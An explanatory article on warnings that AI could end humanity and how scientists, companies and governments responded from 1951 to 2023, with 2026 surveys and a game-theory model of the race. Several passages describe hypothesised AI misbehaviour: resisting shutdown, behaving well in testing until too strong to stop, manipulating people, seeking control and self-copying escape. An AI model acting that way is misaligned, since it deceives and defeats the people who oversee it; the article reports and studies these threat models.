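# Warnings that AI could end humanity: how the public and politicians responded

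## What is being warned of, who warns, and what "exploited" means

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A world in which people survive but can never again overrule the machines that run it would count. Scientists have discussed the possibility since the mid-twentieth century. Since 2023, the heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, have joined them.

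In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives signed the best-known warning, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had recently left Google (Michigan Public, 2023). Altman's own company was working hard to advance the technology he was warning about, which understandably made people suspicious. The usual complaint is that companies, politicians and governments exploit the danger for profit, votes or national advantage when somebody ought to be managing it. How fair that is depends partly on how real the danger is and partly on what "exploit" and "manage" mean.

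### The argument behind the warnings

Frontier developers are trying to build systems more capable than people, and eventually superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026 the US executive branch has also used that word as its official name for AI in general.) Developers train a modern system by rewarding the outputs they like, rather than writing its goals line by line, and this does not reliably determine what the system will pursue in situations that the training never included. The field calls this failure misalignment, which Fortune (2026) defines as goals or behaviour that diverge from what the developers intended, possibly without showing it until the system gains more autonomy or capability. People can correct or switch off a misaligned system that is weaker than they are, but they may not be able to do so with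 one that plans better than they do. A developer that stops to make sure it can control its system risks losing to one that does not.

Much of the present urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing and training their successors, each generation perhaps building the next faster than people could. This was long a thought experiment, but *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that the abilities of today's systems in programming, mathematics and research have made it plausible, and that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about how it would turn out. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control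 them. The statement adds that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

The argument depends heavily on that pressure. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared the companies' position to a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Whether this is the right game depends on the size of the risk. In an invented example, two companies each get 3 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets nothing, except that with probability *r* the race ends in a catastrophe worth −10 to everybody. Against a rival that holds back, racing is then worth 4(1 − *r*) − 10*r*, or 4 − 14*r*, which is more than 3 only if *r* is below one in fourteen, about 7 percent. Above that level, even a purely selfish company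 would prefer to hold back if it could be sure its rival would too. If the rival races regardless, a company that holds back faces much the same danger and loses the prize, so it races.

The exact threshold means nothing, and a worse catastrophe would lower it. But the structure explains how a company that believes in a 10 percent risk can race and plead for outside restraint in the same week without being hypocritical. The company's plea could also be insincere, and it would look the same to outsiders.

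### How far researchers share the worry

Nearly everyone quotes a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that had polled the field twice before. It invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues for AI research, and 2,778 answered, roughly one in seven. AI Impacts gave differently worded questions to random subsets of them. The plainest version asked how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among the 1,321 people who answered that version. The mean is higher because a minority gave much higher estimates.

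Another version of the question named a cause, human inability to control advanced AI, and the median answer was 10 percent. The higher figure is odd because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Different people answered the two versions, so individual respondents were not necessarily inconsistent, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to believe. Pollsters call a difference caused by phrasing a wording effect. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance of the catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

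Some researchers rejected the exercise altogether. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that asking for a probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI threatens it. AI Impacts had invited him. He read the questions and declined. If many sceptics did the same, the sample leans towards the worried. How far self-selection can go is visible at the other extreme, in the audience of a public event on the subject at Harvard, where *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* records a mean estimate of 50.5 percent before anyone had spoken. (The organisers had also changed the question a little, and two years had passed.)

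A team at University College London instead used an open question, asking more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Its summary is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. This need not contradict AI Impacts' findings. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may well name a more immediate problem when asked what worries them most. Polls of the public show the same gap between worry and priority. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten respondents to the London survey said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent wanted to push ahead.

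*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the 2023 survey question word for word to several hundred AI models and analysed the answers of 241. These models learn from human writing, including a good deal about that survey, so their answers are closer to a repetition of what people have written than to an independent estimate.

All of these human surveys predate the events of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer one that November, in which more than half of the participating researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is a stronger position than rejecting maximum speed, yet a larger share took it than had rejected maximum speed in the London survey. The difference may not mean that the profession has changed its mind, because the two surveys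 put different questions to different people, and who chose to answer matters as much here as it did in 2023. A preference for slowing down also can't be converted into a probability of extinction, since a researcher might want a slower pace because of jobs, hacking or the difficulty of keeping up.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. Many considered the automation of AI research the field's most urgent risk, but they disagreed about when it would happen and whether it would lead to runaway improvement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the expert panel's forecasts imply that an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of the world's population is five times as likely if progress is rapid as if it is slow. Optimists and pessimists gave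 the same reason, that fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt.

The highest numbers come from people who work or have worked on making AI safe. Insiders call such an estimate a "p(doom)", and *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) described the shock when millions of people learned in September 2026 that researchers routinely trade these figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*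 (2026) that he sees "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI, but gave no date. These estimates cover different periods and conditions, so they shouldn't be ranked by size. Williams's assumes that governments do nothing, so it could be right even if extinction is unlikely.

That month, Paul Christiano, who helped develop the standard method of training AI on human feedback, said he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", but he gave no numerical estimate (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

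### The sceptical case

Sceptics mostly don't offer a lower number, but object that any estimate of the risk lacks a solid basis. There are no known cases of other civilisations building superintelligence from which to calculate a survival rate, so a researcher's estimate of 10 percent rests on intuition, including the intuitions of colleagues who read the same books. The chain of steps is also long. AI that improves AI exists, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* points out that such results do not by themselves show that general intelligence will keep accelerating on its own.

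In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), the science writer Philip Ball says he thinks the AI industry imposed the story that AI could end humanity. He says technology companies spent years cultivating an image of exceptional men whose inventions ordinary people cannot understand, and drew on a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines. In his account, journalists then assumed that the builders knew best and hardly asked how they had come to be the experts. Ball suspects that the builders have come to believe their own myth, and does not accuse them of lying. Other critics emphasize the harms AI already does, such as those to workers, and say talk of extinction draws attention away from them.

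The sceptics have a strong case against the numbers. Knowing how to train a model gives nobody special insight into whether institutions will cope with it, and a percentage makes a hunch look like a measurement. It is less clear that this is a reason for calm, because evidence too weak to support an estimate of 10 percent is also too weak to support one of 0.01 percent. The claim that the story originated with the industry also fits poorly with Ball's own history of the idea, which mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stephen Hawking's warnings. Neither man was selling AI, so the industry did not invent the story, though it may well have amplified it and bent it to its purposes.

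### Three things people mean by "exploited"

People who say that someone is exploiting or weaponising the risk may mean a commercial, partisan or strategic use, and each needs its own evidence. Showing that someone benefits is not enough, because a true warning can benefit the person who gives it. The evidence must also show that the benefit shapes what they say or do, and that the danger is no smaller as a result.

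The commercial charge is that companies talk about extinction to gain publicity, investment or favourable rules. Such talk implies that their products are powerful. The charge comes from two camps that agree on little else. Some, like Ball, regard the danger as largely a story. Others think it real and accuse the companies of trading on their reputation for caution while making things worse. *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a long-standing campaigner against the danger, targets the company that has perhaps talked most about safety. Good evidence for either camp would be internal documents that treat warnings as marketing, or a company that calls for regulation in speeches but lobbies against the bill. Rules that cost small rivals more than the company proposing them would also count (regulatory capture).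 Evidence against the charge would be a company accepting disadvantages that its competitors avoid. Altman said, according to Axios, that a security breach in the summer of 2026 forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. The pause was a disadvantage of this kind, though pausing after an accident is weaker evidence than pausing before one.

The partisan charge covers both stoking the fear and denying it in order to win votes. A politician who calls the danger a hoax because the other side has taken it up is exploiting the issue as much as one who stokes alarm for votes. Signs of this are a position that changes with the polls, the donors or the party leader while the facts stay the same, or a gap between what politicians tell voters and how they vote. In the autumn of 2026, the parties could still compete for voters' trust on AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial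 intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that few Americans thought either major party had an advantage in handling it.

The strategic charge is that governments use the danger as a reason to build faster or to take security powers over the technology. Officials usually argue that slowing AI at home would give the lead to a rival country, most often China. Ortutay and Sanders note that President Donald Trump has opposed a slowdown for this reason. The argument may be sincere, because the arithmetic above shows that restraint achieves little against a rival that will race regardless. But by the same arithmetic, a government that fears the technology and refuses to slow down only because of its rival should be eager for a deal that binds both. A government that refuses to slow down alone and shows no interest in such a deal probably wants the lead for its own sake. Security powers can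 be judged by whether officials use them on the catastrophic risks that justified them or on something else.

### What would count as managing it

In 2024 three winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and a dozen other scientists asked governments to work together on regulation (Fortune, 2024). They feared malicious use and loss of human control. Proposals since then differ widely in detail, but four elements recur, and they give a reasonable standard for judging what governments have done.

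- Binding rules. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment pays no legal penalty. A rule binds when a regulator or a court can punish a breach severely enough that a very rich company would rather comply.
- Independent testing. People whom the developer does not employ examine a model before its release, with enough access to find what is wrong, and may publish what they find.
- Power to halt. Some authority outside the company can stop a training run or withdraw a model, on grounds that the law sets out in advance.
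- International agreement. The countries with frontier developers, which means at least the United States and China, accept the same limits and can check that the other side keeps to them.

Rules, outside testing, the power to order a halt and international agreement are each worth much less without the others. Rules without outside testing depend on the company's own account of its models, and testing without the power to order a halt produces only reports. A national halt without agreement abroad is open to the race argument, that other countries would continue and get ahead.

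Even some of the boldest proposals address only part of this problem. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, but it does not call for a slowdown yet. A bill by progressive US lawmakers Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would go much further. According to Common Dreams, a left-leaning news site, it would ban superintelligence and pause AI development until safeguards exist.

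International agreement is probably the hardest part. In *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (CNA, 2026), one expert said that getting companies and countries to slow the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Experts also disagree about whether governments will act in time. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to push governments into protective measures before a very large one happened. When the Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, more than 80 percent expected AI governance to be fragmented, and 5 percent expected domestic institutions to keep pace with the technology.

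## Before 2023: early warnings and why governments did not act on them

Most of the people who warned about thinking machines before 2023 were not selling AI, and they usually spoke to audiences who could do little about the danger. Few asked governments to act. The clearest exceptions were the computer scientist Bill Joy, in 2000, and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, in 2017. Their appeals drew a good deal of attention but did not lead to any new rules.

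### Turing, Wiener and Good

The mathematician Alan Turing, who had worked out the basic principles of the computer, warned about thinking machines in 1951 but asked nothing of the government. In a BBC radio talk on 15 May, which survives as *A Transcript of Turing's Lecture* (1951), he said that a machine able to think might think better than people do. Even if people kept it subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he said, the species would feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, 2019). He went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme. He said we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and cited Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which people have destroyed their machines to prevent this.

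Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), explained how people might lose control of machines. He spoke to a meeting of scientists in Chicago in December 1959 and published the lecture in Science as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He argued that a machine that learns develops tactics its designer did not foresee. It also works faster than people can follow, so they may understand what it is doing only after it has finished. His evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who wrote it.

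Speed matters because the machine's instructions may be wrong. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped it. Likewise, if the rules of a war game did not count national survival, a machine trained on it could sacrifice the nation to win on points. This is close to what researchers now call misalignment. Wiener asked his audience to use their imagination before rushing to use new powers, but he proposed no law.

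Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer behind the checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he says that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from rules the programmer wrote. This answered the fear that machines would rebel, but Wiener's main worry was that a machine could do harm by following its instructions, as the bottle factory does when it bankrupts its owner.

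By 1964 the argument had reached popular magazines. Wiener was well known when U.S. News & World Report interviewed him for *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, having recently received the National Medal of Science at the White House. Asked how anyone could restrain further automation, he answered that people had restrained advances before and that nobody has to use a new weapon immediately. Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, told the magazine that stopping the technology would be like stopping a river, though one could build dams to control the flow. When the interviewer asked about the Soviet Union, Wiener said he thought the Soviets were slightly behind in hardware and ahead in theory, but he did not conclude that America should hurry.

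I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war, began *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected these machines to design still better ones, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that writers usually drop this condition.

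Good later changed his mind. In a biographical note he wrote for an award ceremony in 1998, he suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat found it among Good's papers. Good thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. He never put this pessimistic version of the race argument to a government.

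### Joy asks for limits

Joy was better placed to be heard. He was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and had co-chaired the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (Karin, 2000). In *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a long article for Wired magazine, he grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might produce things that copy themselves. He warned that a self-copying robot or organism, unlike a bomb, can multiply out of control, and that small groups could build one without rare materials or large facilities. He expected computers powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, and thought a robot species would then be only a small step away.

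Joy proposed relinquishment, in which humanity would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit its pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. The United States had set a precedent by unilaterally giving up biological weapons, and treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. To verify compliance, he wanted inspections similar to those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale, covering private laboratories and computer networks. Scientists would take an ethical oath and report violations. Joy admitted that this would reduce privacy and meet strong resistance, and that commercial technology would be harder to police than the atomic bomb had been.

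Karin reported that the article was "getting a lot of buzz", and Joy also appeared on CNN. But people who knew the subject told him that his worries were nothing new. Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer whose judgement he trusted, said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy raised the matter at Aspen Institute events and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences study it, but no government took up relinquishment.

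His remark that "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers" reads oddly today. As chief scientist of a large technology company, he evidently thought such warnings were bad for business, or at least didn't help it. This doesn't settle whether they became good for business later, when companies were raising money to build the technology the warnings were about.

### Bostrom, Hawking and the 2015 letter

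Campaigners had meanwhile been trying to distance their warnings from the robots in films. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit group, wrote that a "robot rebellion" was science fiction and that indifference was a more plausible danger than malice, because AI systems might use up resources that people need to live. Bostrom developed this argument most fully in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue almost any goal. Whatever the goal, the system would usually have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He added that a system that understood its situation might behave well until it was too strong to stop, in which case good behaviour in testing would prove little. Bostrom mainly wanted researchers and donors to work on how to control such systems.

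Stephen Hawking brought the idea to a far larger public. In May 2014 he and three other scientists, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wrote in The Independent that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. The article opened with the release of the film *Transcendence* and warned readers against dismissing the subject as fiction. It said too little serious research was being done, but did not ask for regulation. In October Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that he was increasingly inclined to favour some national or international oversight. He also compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and newspapers gave that comparison more attention than his support for oversight. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race".

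In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on research priorities, which thousands of people signed, including Hawking, Musk and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. It called for research to make AI reliable and beneficial, so that systems do what people want. Hardly anyone could object to that, which helps explain both why so many people signed and why no politician had to respond. The money that followed was private, with Musk giving 10 million dollars.

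### What officials wrote

The Obama administration addressed these warnings in October 2016, when a committee of its National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI with general human abilities was at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified. The committee wanted the government to deal with existing safety, security and privacy problems and fund research on later ones. It also wanted companies to keep the government informed about progress towards major milestones.

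A companion document, the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, discussed recursive self-improvement by name. It recommended research on how to confine such systems during evaluation and check that they keep to their designers' goals. The government had therefore understood the argument and treated it as a subject for research. A third report, in December, dealt with jobs.

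The committee's plan to prepare slowly and regulate later made sense if there really were decades to prepare. It proposed watching for milestones to see the danger coming in time, but nobody was obliged to act when one was reached. President Barack Obama joked to Wired in 2016 that somebody should stay close to the power cord, which was roughly what Turing had suggested in 1951.

Later government documents gave the risk only slightly more attention. President Donald Trump's February 2019 executive order on AI focused on maintaining American leadership. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 sorted systems by their intended use, such as hiring or policing, and had no category for systems that might escape control. The British government said in its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021 that it took the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI seriously, but it created no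 binding rule in response.

### Musk and the governors

On 15 July 2017, Musk spoke to the National Governors Association in Providence, Rhode Island. More than 30 governors attended, according to The Singju Post's transcript. His host was Brian Sandoval of Nevada, who had expressed pride in his state's Tesla battery factory in the association's *Nevada Governor Brian Sandoval Announces Elon Musk To Appear*. Musk called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" (Morris 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*) and said he had access to the most advanced systems.

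e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview* includes a transcript in which Musk argues for regulating AI early. He said regulators are normally set up only after bad things happen, the public protests, and companies resist for years. In his view, society survived this delay with cars, aircraft and drugs because none of them threatened civilisation as a whole, but with AI, waiting for an accident could leave it too late to act. He also argued that competition prevents any company from holding back alone, so only a regulator can make all the teams pause until it is satisfied that continuing is safe. According to GeekWire, he had in mind something like a Federal Artificial Intelligence Administration.

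Musk's warning impressed John Hickenlooper, the Democratic governor of Colorado. Interviewed in KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he said that "you could have heard a pin drop" and that he had thought about the warning more than anything else at the meeting. He worried that AI could shut off a city's electricity or water, and suggested that governors of both parties work on solutions together, as they were doing on health care. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, told Musk that he had spent his time in office cutting regulations and was surprised to hear a call for new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with".

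Both men pressed Musk for specifics. CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* reports his answer that government should first get a better understanding of what developers were achieving. He said people would be extremely afraid once they knew. This was a sensible first step, but a much smaller one than creating a regulator with the power to make everyone pause. By August, an article by Korosec (2017) was headlined *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*. Musk had also made his demand to governors, who could not create a federal agency but could have proposed laws in their own states.

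Musk also met several governors privately in Providence. CBS News confirmed that direct car sales to customers, which some states restricted to Tesla's disadvantage, came up in three of those meetings. He did not mention the issue in his public remarks. According to NPR (2017), the journalist Maureen Dowd had already cited critics who thought he was less interested in saving the world than in "buffing his brand". Musk lobbied for Tesla in the private meetings, as one would expect of its chief executive, but the meetings don't show that he used the AI warning to do it. A regulator able to halt every developer would also have been an odd request if he only wanted publicity.

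Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, gave the best-known answer. When a viewer asked about Musk's fears during a live video on 23 July, Zuckerberg said that he was optimistic, that he didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and that he found it "pretty irresponsible". He argued that AI would make cars safer and diagnoses better, and that opposing it meant opposing those benefits. Two days later Musk wrote on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about it and that "his understanding of the subject is limited". Neither man addressed the other's point, since safer cars are compatible with a danger from much more capable systems, and Musk had asked for oversight rather than an end to AI.

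Researchers gave better reasons for doubt. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, told NPR that people project their own nature onto machines. He said the desire to dominate goes with testosterone, not intelligence. Andrew Ng, who had led AI work at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, had said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He considered job losses the more pressing problem. LeCun's argument applies to a machine that wants power, but hardly to the indifferent machine that Bostrom described. Ng's argument was about timing, and in 2017 most officials would have agreed with him. Zuckerberg and LeCun also worked for a company that was investing heavily in AI, so people could question their motives as well as those of the people giving the warnings.

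### Why so little came of it

Film imagery did distract from the warnings. *Will the computer outwit man?*, a long article by Burck in Fortune in 1964, opened with Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. Some of the people giving warnings added to the problem, as when Wiener drew on fairy tales and Musk spoke of robots killing people in the street. Such images encouraged experts, including Samuel and LeCun, to refute the wrong claim. But they do not explain the decisions of officials who were not distracted by them. The White House committee considered the actual argument, and Hickenlooper was thinking about power stations.

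The lack of a working system explains more of the inaction. Joy wrote that intelligent machines had always seemed remote during his career because software seemed so fragile and so clearly unable to think. Ducey's objection and the White House's estimate of "decades" also relied on the absence of such a system. Musk conceded in Providence that people would not know how to react until they saw the harm. The timing also fits, because governments began to act within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, although the argument had hardly changed since Bostrom's book.

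Turing, Wiener and Good made no specific request. Joy described a ban with inspections, but he got no further than they did. Musk asked for a regulator, then retreated to asking for a study. Only the mildest request, for research, fared well, and the White House endorsed it in 2016. On this small record, the opposition a proposal would provoke seems to have mattered more than its precision. A government could fund research without annoying anyone, while a ban like Joy's would have set it against whole industries.

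Disagreement among experts gave politicians a respectable reason to wait. Burck found that AI researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" even about what they had already achieved. Samuel told him that building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. The article also quoted a cost of more than a quintillion dollars for duplicating the brain's cells and connections, but its own figures (10 billion cells at 5 cents each, with about 100 connections per cell at a cent each) come to roughly 10 billion dollars.

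The optimists were no more reliable. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before 2000. After forecasts like these, an official in 2016 had fair grounds for discounting the next one. But experts still disagreed after 2022, when governments started to act, so disagreement alone cannot explain why they had not acted earlier. It was easiest for governments to wait while even many of the people who were worried thought the danger was a long way off.

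## 2023: open letters, a Senate hearing and the first AI safety summit

Earlier warnings had lacked a working system to show officials, and ChatGPT provided one. OpenAI released the much more capable GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and within weeks some of the best-known people in the field asked companies and governments to slow down. Governments responded before the end of the year, which was new, but usually with milder measures than people had asked for.

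### The request for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include every key developer, but other AI research could continue. If the labs did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared, independently audited safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

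The letter asks whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take all the jobs, develop into minds that might replace humanity, or put control of civilisation at risk, though it does not use the word "extinction". It also quotes OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced efforts to limit the growth of computing power, and replies, "We agree. That point is now."

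The early signatories included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton. About 1,000 people had signed the letter when the press first reported it, and more than 30,000 had signed by September.

No company paused. Altman told an audience at MIT in April that the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. The criticism was fair, because nobody knew how to measure in advance whether a system would be more powerful than GPT-4, and the letter offered no method. But he also said that OpenAI was not training a successor, and some weeks later he said that one was still far off, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). By his own account, then, OpenAI was not doing what the signatories wanted it to stop. It could have promised not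 to start for six months with little change to its plans, but it did not.

Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Google was building Gemini, which it presented in December as better than GPT-4. Gizmodo (2023) concluded in October that the pause had been "more like a firing gun", because Meta and Amazon had also moved resources into the race. Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter with his colleague Anthony Aguirre, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected it to stop the companies, because their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

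No government imposed the moratorium, though governments could stop AI products when they wanted to. Italy's data protection regulator forced ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks that spring over privacy. China required companies to get approval before offering chatbots to the public, largely to control their output. In Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), Aguirre cites the Chinese system as proof that governments can slow AI down if they choose.

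Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter was "virtue signaling" and had damaged its organisers' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Other critics accused the signatories of exaggerating what language models could do. Axios thought the letter had made it normal to express deep fears about AI, even though its call for a pause had failed.

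### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He also gave his age, 75, as a reason. He said Google had "acted very responsibly", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

Hinton had long believed computer models were less powerful than the brain, but had recently changed his mind. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, explains why. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and by Hinton's estimate the technology behind ChatGPT had at most a trillion. Yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, so he suspected it learned in a better way. Copies of a model can also share what they learn almost instantly, whereas a physicist needs years to teach a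 student.

Hinton warned at a conference that week that somebody would sooner or later let these systems set their own subgoals, according to MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said they would soon seek more control, because control helps with almost any goal. Bostrom had made much the same argument in 2014. Hinton added that such a system would not need to operate machinery, because it could manipulate people into doing that for it.

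He said much less about what to do. He thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but naive to expect it, given the competition between Google and Microsoft and between the United States and China. He suggested a treaty against weaponised AI, modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Hamilton points out that the convention did not prevent chlorine and sarin attacks in Syria. His one hopeful thought was that an AI takeover would be bad for every country, so they all had a reason to cooperate.

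Others had made his argument before, but he was unusually hard to dismiss because he had helped invent the technology and had given up a senior job in the industry to criticise it freely.

### Altman asks for a licensing agency

On 16 May Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had the same choice with AI.

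Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, reproduces the hearing. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three specific rules. Altman proposed:

- a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could take the licence away
- safety standards, including tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape
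- audits by experts who belong to neither the company nor the agency.

He told other senators that he was thinking of future systems far more powerful than GPT-4, and that the rules should not stop the work of small companies and open-source developers. Asked how a law could define the systems that need a licence, he said the easiest way, though perhaps not the best, would be to go by the computing power used to train them.

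Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the industry, wanted safety reviews like those for new drugs, and an agency able to recall products. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency. She argued that the law should regulate particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than the technology itself, and that existing regulators could start immediately. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power, which requires a licence, and said he couldn't understand Montgomery's position. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among the senators who supported an agency.

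Extinction came up at the hearing, but the discussion quickly moved away from it. Blumenthal quoted an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman gave a long answer about jobs. Marcus remarked that employment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. When pressed, Altman said he feared that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. Kennedy more bluntly asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone. Altman was testifying under oath to people who could legislate, but he described the danger he had written about only in vague terms.

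Altman was nevertheless asking for a regulator with real power over his own company, which was more than Musk had settled for in 2017. On the day of the hearing, Fortune (2023) reported no immediate sign of sweeping new rules. Congress never created the regulator, although in September Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, published an outline for a law with an independent licensing body. When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he asked for regulation that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

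### The extinction statement

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of the three leading developers signed it: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Hinton, Bengio, a former president of Estonia and professors from Chinese universities also signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). No leader from Meta, Facebook's parent company, signed.

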